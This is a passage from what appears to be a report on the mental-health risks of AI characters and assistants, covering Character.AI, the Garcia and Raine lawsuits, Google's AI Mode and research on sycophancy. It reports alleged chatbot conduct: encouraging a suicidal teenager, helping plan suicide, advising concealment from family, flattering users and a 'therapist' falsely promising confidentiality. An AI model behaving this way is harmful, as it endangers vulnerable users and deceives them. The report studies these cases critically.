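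A proper test would randomly assign players of the same game to scripted or generated characters, then record their playing time, spending, sleep and control over their gaming for several months. The first week would not be enough, because the novelty of a talking Vader may wear off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm model's advantage in engagement had shrunk considerably by the twentieth session.

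### When an insult is part of the game

If Vader calls a player a pitiful shot after a lost fight, few people would consider it harmful. The player chose a game with a villain in it, the insult is about a skill that matters only in the game, and the player can leave. A manager who said the same thing to an employee would probably mean it and could affect the employee's job.

The fiction protects a player less when a line concerns who they are outside the game. A slur clearly does, but one of Vader's milder replies is borderline. When a player said they had asked whether he spoke Spanish, he called the language "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". This suits an imperial villain, and many Spanish speakers may have laughed, but a child who gets teased at school for speaking Spanish might not have.

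Generated characters can cross this line more easily because they respond to what the player tells them. When a scripted villain says "I know where you live", every player hears the same words and can tell that the threat is empty. But if a child mentions their home town and a generated villain names it ten minutes later, the fictional threat contains a real fact, and the child may not be sure how the character knew it.

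AI characters should also drop the fiction when a player is speaking seriously. Epic Games says its AI characters direct players who express thoughts of self-harm to professional help. Players often talk about dying in the game, though, so a character may first have to ask whether a player who says "I want to die" means it or is just upset about a bad round.

When a Fortnite match ends, Vader disappears and the player has a natural moment to stop, a protection that open-ended character chat lacks.

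## Role-play as entertainment: Character.AI

Character.AI also offers heroes, villains and characters from games, but chats with them don't end when a match does. Its operator, Character Technologies, marketed it as entertainment, and in October 2026 Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* still described it as an "artificial intelligence entertainment platform". But the families who sued the company described harms usually associated with companion chatbots, including dependence, withdrawal from other people and, in the worst cases, suicide.

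### A greeting but no ending

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users make the characters. A creator needs only a name and a greeting, but can add details such as a personality and a past. A language model then plays the part. Unless the creator hides the character, anyone can open it and reply to the greeting. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 18 million characters and more than 20 million active users.

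The greeting often sets a scene. In one greeting, the user has to do a school project with the class bully, who sneers at them for looking weak. The form has no field for an ending, and the character replies for as long as the user keeps writing.

Replika gives each user one lasting character, while Character.AI lets users role-play with many, such as a wizard and a prince on the same day. But if a Character.AI user returns to the same character every night for a year, there is little difference between the two apps.

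### Mafia bosses, bullies and bodyguards

In 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions of 5.76 million characters. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. The median character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users in the popular group and about 800 in the random sample, so the popular group is much better evidence of what people choose to talk to.

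| What the creator's text contained | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| A character from an existing game, show or other work | 39% | 57% |
| A power imbalance, such as boss and assistant | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |

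The categories overlap, and "intimate" covers characters ranging from a husband to a secret crush. Many characters are stock figures from romance novels, such as the mafia boss with a soft spot for the user. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Julia Kieserman says the characters generally seem "more similar to fan fiction, rather than as a replacement for companionship".

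*A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which covers more than 3 million characters, finds that the troubled relationships between female users and male characters closely resemble those in existing romance fiction. People also ask general-purpose assistants for this kind of story. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), about half of the requests for fiction were for fan fiction, and over a quarter were sexually explicit. Wanting such stories is therefore poor evidence that someone is looking for a substitute partner.

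However, Kieserman and colleagues read descriptions of characters, not conversations with them. Someone who opens a mafia romance every night may come for the affection, even though its creator wrote it as fiction. The team also studied 2,078 Reddit posts, which describe both kinds of use. Some people used characters to get past writer's block. One user valued the experience of "being loved or taken care of by a significant other", which they had never had offline. Another, who had averaged almost seven hours a day on the app, said it had made them lonelier.

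The team searched for posts about "addiction", so the posts show that some users worry about compulsive use but not how common it is. Some described lost sleep, skipped classes and neglected friends. Others were grateful for an escape, and one said the app had helped them move away from more harmful addictions.

The comparison with fan fiction therefore fits the material better than the users. It also overlooks that the user is part of the story. When a jealous hero in a novel tells the heroine to stop seeing her friends, the reader can simply enjoy the drama. On Character.AI, the hero says this to the user, who can act on it in real life. A possessive character may be doing exactly what its creator asked for, but researchers count discouraging contact with other people as a harmful behaviour in companion chatbots.

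### Two weeks of role-play

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 adults who already used role-play companions. They couldn't record conversations on Character.AI, so they built a similar platform with 500 of its popular characters and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate the replies. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week, then spent a week without the characters.

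Before they started, participants answered questionnaires about depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and a computer program sorted them into four groups. The largest group, 57 people, had low scores on all three measures. The other 45, or 44%, were in groups with more anxiety, more loneliness or a combination of problems. The study had excluded people with serious mental health conditions, so distress may be more common among users in general. But the participants were volunteers from Facebook and Reddit, so the proportions may not match those among Character.AI's users.

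Mood rose on average during the daily sessions, though in the mainly anxious group the change could easily have been due to chance. Mentors and supportive friends lifted mood in every group, while romantic partners and antagonists had more mixed effects. Over the first week, depression scores fell in two of the three distressed groups.

In one of those groups, with only ten people, depression scores rose again during the week without the characters. Deng and colleagues call this rise significant and present it as a sign that short-term relief can hide later deterioration. But the test result they report, Z = 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, while the printed value is 0.040. At 0.29, a trend at least this strong would turn up in 29% of such studies even if nothing had changed. The study also had no comparison group without characters, so it can't show that the chats caused either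 the relief or the rebound.

The team used an automatic filter to look for violence, harassment, hate, sex and self-harm in 17,305 pairs of messages, then checked what it had flagged. About 24% of pairs contained such material in the group with the fewest problems, compared with 9% in the group with high scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety. Most of it was violence or harassment, as one would expect from people enjoying stories about villains. Self-harm was the only category more common in the distressed group, at 0.6% compared with 0.4%. An operator who counted violent scenes to find users at risk would therefore mostly flag healthy people who were enjoying the fiction.

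One person in the team's earlier interviews said that chatting comforted them, but that afterwards they noticed they would rather talk to the character than to people, and felt bad about it. A filter for violent or sexual language would not detect this problem.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company. Tech Justice Law represents the family, so its account gives one side.

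The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's allegations. The court had to treat them as true when deciding whether the case could continue, but they were never tested at trial.

According to the complaint, Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was still rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. He spoke to characters that claimed to be a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations became romantic and sexual. The complaint alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team, and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his problems.

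That character had asked him to stay loyal to it and not to take a romantic interest in other women. Shortly before he died, he wrote that he would come home to it, and it encouraged him to.

Separated lovers in a fantasy romance often talk about coming home. But the boy had already mentioned suicide, according to his family's lawyers, so he could have meant suicide when he talked about coming home. A system playing a lover will tend to reply in character rather than step out of the story to ask what he meant.

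If the allegations are true, Sewell was emotionally dependent on the character. Even then, it is less certain that he would have lived without the app, since he may have had other troubles that the complaint leaves out.

Garcia also blamed particular design choices. The complaint alleges that characters used hesitations such as "uhm", appeared to type like a person and often insisted they were real. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In her view, these features served to hold children's attention.

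### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The company's main defence depended on treating Character.AI as entertainment. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes users' right to receive what the characters say. It compared the characters to those in video games, a medium the US Supreme Court has protected. Its lawyers warned that a ruling against it could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report carried by Middle Tennessee State University.

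On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She found the resemblance to games insufficient because games are protected for communicating ideas, and the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so as well. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's question about whether a human has made an expressive choice when an AI system makes the decision.

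Conway left the question open, although both sides sometimes describe the ruling as if she had gone further. Tech Justice Law writes that she concluded chatbot outputs lack the human intent needed for speech, but the order contains no such final conclusion. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she analyzed the issue only cursorily and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

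FIRE's objection has some force on this platform in particular. A person wrote each character's greeting, and the user writes half of the conversation, but neither wrote the model's replies, which were the main subject of the lawsuit. The comparison with a game's scripted villain is weakest for those replies, because a studio has approved the villain's lines.

### Defects in the app and ideas in the story

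The company also argued that Character.AI was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In an earlier case, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court rejected her product liability claim because any harm came from the game's ideas.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, giving users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and giving characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

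This makes liability depend on a product's design instead of its purpose, so a homework helper with human mannerisms and no age check could face the same kind of claim. But design and expression would be hard to separate at trial. For example, if a character begs a teenager not to see anyone else, the plea expresses jealousy in a story, but letting a child talk to a character playing a possessive lover is a design decision.

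Conway also let claims against Google continue, but she dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her, partly because the alleged conduct had been directed at her son. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that an early win like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

### The settlement and the age limit

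Garcia's lawyers brought a similar case in Texas in December 2024 over alleged harm to two other minors, according to AEI, an American think tank. In January 2026 the company settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The Garcia case formally ended with a dismissal in October 2026. No court found Character Technologies, its founders or Google liable, and a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

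By then the company had changed the product, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company as calling its measures "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 the company also announced that it would monitor conversations more and give users who mention suicide or self-harm more help in finding support.

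The age limit removed, for children, the feature that most clearly separates Character.AI from an ordinary game. It may have protected many of them, but it works only if the company knows who is a child, and it doesn't protect a vulnerable 19-year-old. All the distressed participants in Deng's study were adults.

Moderation of the characters themselves also had gaps. Kieserman and colleagues reported a character whose description called it a "pedophile", and it was still on the platform several months later.

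### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. The announcement linked to support resources and told users how to download their data. This gave them more warning than Replika's users got before the change they grieved over.

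Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their allegation that the company had marketed its platform as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks".

The dispute then turned to users' conversations. In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for the app and its user data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

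Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's 2 December statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that state regulators were still resisting the sale. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million.

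The sale is not yet final. The court will consider it on 7 and 8 December. Under its terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company says the buyer wants to run the platform and will receive adults' conversations so that those users can keep using their accounts. The transferred accounts could still include those of teenagers who gave a false age.

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which consumer groups talked to a character that posed as a therapist. The character told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." This was false, because the company stored the conversations. Users who believed it might have told the character things they had never told anyone, so these records are more sensitive than those of a shooting game, which mostly show what players did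 in the game.

### Did the word "entertainment" hide the real purpose?

The states' allegation suggests one explanation for the whole case: the company sold a companion as a game. This has some support, since most of the popular characters offer intimacy, and a character that claims to be a licensed therapist has little to do with entertainment. A character's label also doesn't guarantee how it will behave. In the test from Singapore, the platform's "therapist" behaved much like its "bully".

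But romance is also one of the most popular forms of entertainment, so intimacy doesn't prove that companionship was the real purpose. Some Reddit users complained about bad writing, saying that characters spoiled the plot by, for example, proposing marriage after a single compliment. The company's internal documents might show what it intended, but the Garcia case ended before they could be examined at trial.

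Calling the app entertainment could do harm even if the company believed the label. Parents are likely to judge it as they would a game, checking for violence or bad language instead of asking whether their child has fallen in love with a character. Garcia alleges that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

### Knowing that the character is fictional

A more plausible explanation is that most users treat Character.AI as fiction, but a vulnerable minority do not. This fits the romance plots in the New York study and the violent stories that Deng's healthiest participants enjoyed. But the minority may be large if close to 44% of users have some of the problems found in Deng's sample.

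Users also can't be neatly divided by whether they think the character is real. The complaint alleges that Sewell did not understand that the characters weren't real, yet he wrote to them under invented names, such as "Daenero", as role-players often do. Other users know they are talking to a chatbot and still struggle to stop. One Reddit user, who evidently knew the chatbot wasn't a person, worried about never finding a partner as perfect as it.

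What a user gives up for role-play is a better sign of harm than what they believe about the character. Someone who spends Saturday evening role-playing a mafia romance and meets friends on Sunday probably has a hobby. If they stop sleeping, skip school or avoid their friends to stay with the same character, it no longer matters much that the story began as fiction. The same person could go from the hobby to this kind of dependence after a bereavement or a break-up, even if the app stayed the same.

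Built-in endings, like those of some Tamagotchis, might make that change less likely. A story could end when the mafia boss is caught or the couple sail away, and the user could then start another. This would take little from people who came for the plot, but it could hurt someone attached to the character. The operator should therefore tell users about the ending from the start and offer help to anyone who finds it hard to accept.

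## General-purpose assistants: when homework help turns into confiding

The families who sued over Character.AI objected to characters in stories. Two other lawsuits involve general-purpose assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini that help with almost anything. The conversations in these cases allegedly began with an ordinary web search and with homework. If the families' accounts are right, people can become emotionally dependent on an assistant that its operator never offered as a companion.

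### A search engine on a school laptop

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, sued Google. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). But she could still use Google's search engine, which includes AI Mode, a chat feature that runs on Gemini.

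In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers say that Google's AI first appeared in response to an ordinary search and that Emma began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025. By March she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. According to the complaint, the chatbot told her that she had several serious psychiatric disorders, helped her plan her suicide and advised her on hiding her distress from her family. She once asked it, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions".

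That month, the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written, and her parents stepped in in time.

Google said it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, but one of the family's lawyers replies that Emma could keep going back. The family filed the case in a California state court, and Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that it has moved to federal court. The allegations remain untested. The complaint says Emma had no history of mental illness, but a girl who was becoming depressed for another reason might also have started asking an AI about it.

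The school had tried to control the purpose by blocking chatbots and allowing search. This failed because the same model was available through both.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Fortune (2025) reports that he first used ChatGPT for homework and everyday tasks, such as preparing for his driving test, and later confided in it about his mental health. His parents allege that ChatGPT "positioned itself as the only confidant who understood Adam" and blame deliberate design choices, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

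OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company expresses sympathy for the family and says the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

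Both sides rely on counts that prove little on their own. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, but the second figure presumably includes replies that urged him to get help. OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote between them. A referral may do little good if the next reply returns to the dangerous subject. The full transcripts would be much better evidence, and OpenAI has given them to the court.

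In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case. By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There seems to have been no trial or ruling yet on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

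Not all of the newer cases start with homework. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes a Lebanese father's claim that discussing philosophy with ChatGPT convinced his 15-year-old son that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

### Ten states sue OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also say that flattery and imitation of human emotion helped OpenAI retain users and make them dependent on its models. Other harms they list include bad medical advice and damage to critical thinking.

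California also sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Eight of the ten lawsuits are from October and share lawyers and large identical passages. They are better seen as one set of allegations that eight states have adopted than as eight independent pieces of evidence.

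*Litigation Case Study*, from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, notes that Character.AI was marketed as entertainment and ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, yet families make similar complaints about both. The group concludes that the problem extends across chatbot products. That is plausible, since the products share features such as a humanlike manner and open-ended conversations. But lawsuits tend to involve the worst outcomes, so they can't show whether both products are equally risky.

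### How many people confide in an assistant?

Many people use assistants for personal matters without coming to harm. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter had meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally. Practical tasks were the most common use.

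The 31% is probably too high an estimate of confiding, because the question also covered help with important decisions, such as whether to change jobs.

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 ChatGPT users with 101 Replika users and interviewed 30 people. All of them used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika to help with writing. Both groups liked that a chatbot was always available and never lost patience, which is as useful for confiding as for homework help.

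People may also misdescribe their use when they have to pick one purpose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, asked 1,131 American adults for their main reason for using chatbots. Only 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who chose another reason, 46.8% used such words.

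All of these people used Character.AI, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Gemini. Some may also have been describing a character's role in a story, as when a player calls a wizard their friend. Still, the gap shows that a user's stated reason for using a chatbot is an unreliable guide to their relationship with it, and an operator's stated purpose is probably even less reliable.

### Three years of ChatGPT histories

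Surveys can't easily show how one person's use changes. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 300 people to request their chat histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026.

Over time, people asked about a wider range of subjects. Conversations with GPT-4o were more often about health (up 33%) and mental health (up 19%) than those with GPT-3.5, an early model. These are relative increases, so a 19% rise would take a subject from 5 conversations in 100 to about 6. More people also began treating ChatGPT as a companion, and these conversations grew longer. By mid-2025, most participants had revealed personal data.

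ChatGPT's suggestions may help conversations move away from their original purpose. Users followed at least one of its suggestions in almost 50% of conversations, up from about 11%. For example, a pupil might ask for help with a history essay, and the assistant might end its answer by offering to talk about why the deadline is so stressful. If the pupil accepts, the conversation changes purpose without the pupil planning it.

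That example is invented, and the figures don't show how often suggestions led to personal subjects. Longer conversations also contain more suggestions to follow, which could explain part of the rise. Each donor had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, so they were heavier users than most. GPT-4o did the labelling. The study is good evidence that use became more personal in this group, but it didn't measure whether anyone was worse off.

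### A trial that assigned the type of conversation

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested most directly whether the purpose of the conversation or the amount of use matters more. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

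The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three types of conversation. Some received personal prompts, such as what they were grateful for. Others received impersonal ones, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The researchers also randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

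The team measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The first version of the paper reported some differences between the groups, but a revised version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

| What differed | Assigned at random? | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of conversation | Yes | Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open conversation | No significant effect |
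| Text or voice | Yes | Voice looked better than text at first, but the advantage shrank with heavy use | No significant effect |
| Time spent each day | No | More time went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with people | More time still went with worse outcomes |

People with personal prompts did not become clearly more dependent than those who discussed history, though they should have if confiding were the main cause of dependence. In the first version, impersonal topics were even associated with greater dependence among heavy users. This counts against the idea that emotional dependence arises only from companionship.

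The evidence that heavier use causes harm is weaker, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk more. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people talk, perhaps by giving some of them a daily limit. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it.

The type of conversation may still have an effect, even though the trial found no significant ones. With about 327 people per type, it could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which was twice as large, did find that personal conversations increased reliance on the AI. The small effect it found on emotional health would have been almost impossible to detect in the smaller trial.

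In Zhang's survey of Character.AI users, by contrast, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, though those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with questions about emotional depth as well as frequency, so it isn't the same as minutes per day. People can also be attached to an app because it is fun. Neither result justifies treating every heavy user as a person in trouble.

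Participants in the trial were also told to discuss a personal subject for five minutes, which is different from choosing to tell a chatbot a secret late at night. The trial is good evidence about ordinary adults who discuss set topics, but much weaker evidence about people like Adam or Emma, whose conversations were allegedly far longer and darker.

### When adapting to the user becomes flattery

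An assistant that remembers its users can adapt to them, which is the purpose called "accommodate" in the list of eight. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is vegetarian, likes short answers and finds her sister difficult. The assistant is more useful to her if it stops suggesting chicken and keeps its replies brief. But if it also takes her side in every quarrel with her sister, it comforts her instead of giving her good advice.

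*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test how information about a user affects sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Models tended to agree more when they had such information. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of excessive agreement by 45%. The sample was small and the results varied between models, but they suggest that remembering the user can itself encourage flattery.

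Training can also encourage flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal could reward agreement. Together with other changes, it weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

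The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready specifically measured flattery.

Adam Raine died two weeks before this update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His family's complaint concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, the family accuses OpenAI of releasing those versions despite concerns about flattery.

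Some users liked GPT-4o's manner. According to Manoli and colleagues, when OpenAI retired the model in August 2025, complaints led the company to restore it for a time and to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". An operator that wants to reduce flattery may therefore have to disappoint some of its most loyal customers.

### A quarrel and an agreeable adviser

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects the person receiving it. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

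They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot didn't. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

This harm is a side effect of the design, because the feature that makes the assistant pleasant also causes the harm. Users find it hard to notice. A man who has just been told that his brother was entirely to blame has little reason to complain about the answer, and the Turkish pupils likewise didn't notice that they had learned less.

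The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they don't show how many relationships broke down. "Dependence" in the paper's title means wanting to use the chatbot again, which is milder than needing it for comfort. Even so, a person who uses a flattering assistant after every argument could gradually lose the people they might otherwise have confided in, and come to depend on the assistant instead. Only a much longer study could show whether this happens.

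### Are current models better?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave flattering replies less than 6% of the time in tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 also did much better than GPT-4o on DelusionEval, the test based on conversations that had gone badly.

Some operators have made more progress than others, as the gap between Grok and Claude in the Singapore experiment showed. The lawyers in the Google case cite a poor rating for Gemini 3 Flash from KORA, a non-profit research initiative. They say the model failed dozens of measures of how it handles young people's mental health and passed only three. The lawyers chose this rating to support their case, and it doesn't apply to Gemini 4.

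None of these tests measures everyday flattery in a conversation that lasts for months. A model could refuse to support a delusion and still tell a user that all her friends are unreasonable.

### Noticing that the use has changed

One remedy is for the operator to detect when a conversation has become personal or dangerous. The Raine case suggests that detection can work without protecting the user. Fortune reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

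OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gives no results. Long conversations are the right thing to test, since DelusionEval also found more failures when a model was given a long conversation history.

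Scale makes detection harder. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would produce about 4.5 million false alerts, so roughly three of every four alerts would be wrong.

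A false alarm does little harm if the assistant only asks a gentle question or gives a helpline number, but it can do serious harm if the assistant ends the conversation or alerts a parent. The operator should therefore require more certainty before the assistant takes a stronger step.

An operator could also look for a change in habits, such as when a pupil who used to ask ten questions a week starts sending hundreds of messages at night. This reveals less about the pupil than reading every message would. But a pupil studying for an exam may show the same pattern, and nobody seems to have tested whether a warning at that point reduces dependence.

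### Age settings

OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine family sued. The controls let parents limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and alert them if the system detects possible distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They can't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the account. OpenAI later called families' engagement "encouraging", but it gave no figures on how many teenagers the controls cover or what happened after alerts.

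Google should have had less trouble identifying children in schools, such as Emma, who was using a school account. In the week of the lawsuit, Google changed the default settings for pupils. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that Google turned off AI tools by default, including Google Search, but that schools must accept Search's AI features if they switch it back on. BNN Bloomberg reports that the AI features in search were not among the disabled tools.

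A school that wants search without a chatbot seems to have no good option. Emma's lawyers want schools to keep Search off until Google removes AI Mode or makes it safe for every pupil. That would protect some children but deprive many others of an ordinary tool for schoolwork. A careful operator would let the school turn off the chat feature without losing search.

A ban on all AI for pupils would also have a downside, since Gemini improved maths scores when teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around it. Those pupils mostly used it in class and in pairs, which is very different from a child using it alone late at night.

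### Bringing in another person

An assistant can tell a user to seek help, or its operator can contact someone directly. Telling the user is easier and more private, but OpenAI's account of the Raine case shows its limits. The company says that ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals and, according to Claims Journal, that Adam had told the chatbot that people he turned to had ignored him. A user in that position may need help finding someone else to turn to more than another referral.

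Emma's case shows how valuable direct contact can be, although it nearly failed. Her lawyers say that Google's chatbot never alerted the school or her parents. Separate monitoring software did send an alert, but they say it went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier and was still receiving messages because the software was badly configured.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify when the adult might need support. Choosing the contact in advance gives an adult some control, but a teenager may have none, and an alert could make matters worse if the teenager most fears a parent's reaction. Schools and operators could offer more than one possible contact, such as a parent and a counsellor.

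Professional supervision is safer but difficult to provide for so many people. In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies to 106 users. If each clinician could speak to 100 people a week, an operator would need 13,500 clinicians to speak weekly with all 1.35 million people in OpenAI's estimate. Even a perfect system would have to reserve clinicians for the most serious cases.

### What refusal costs

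It would be hard to make a general-purpose assistant refuse all personal conversations, which is the simplest remedy, without making it refuse schoolwork too. A pupil writing about Ophelia's death in *Hamlet* has to discuss suicide, and may need to ask why a character who seems surrounded by people feels alone. If the assistant refuses to answer, it doesn't help with the schoolwork and it teaches the pupil that the subject is forbidden.

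Refusing to help could be worse for a pupil who is writing about Ophelia partly because the play feels close to their own experience. A better reply would help with the essay and ask an open question if something in the pupil's own words was worrying. Too much caution can be unhelpful, as with the therapy app Ash, which did not directly answer most very low-risk questions about suicide.

People who want to talk about a bad day may go elsewhere if a general-purpose assistant won't let them. Companion apps did worse than general-purpose assistants in the Singapore experiment, so a strict assistant could send some of its users to a less safe product. Most people who want this kind of conversation would be better off with an assistant that listened, disagreed when it had reason to, and asked who else they could talk to.

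## Laws that regulate AI by its purpose

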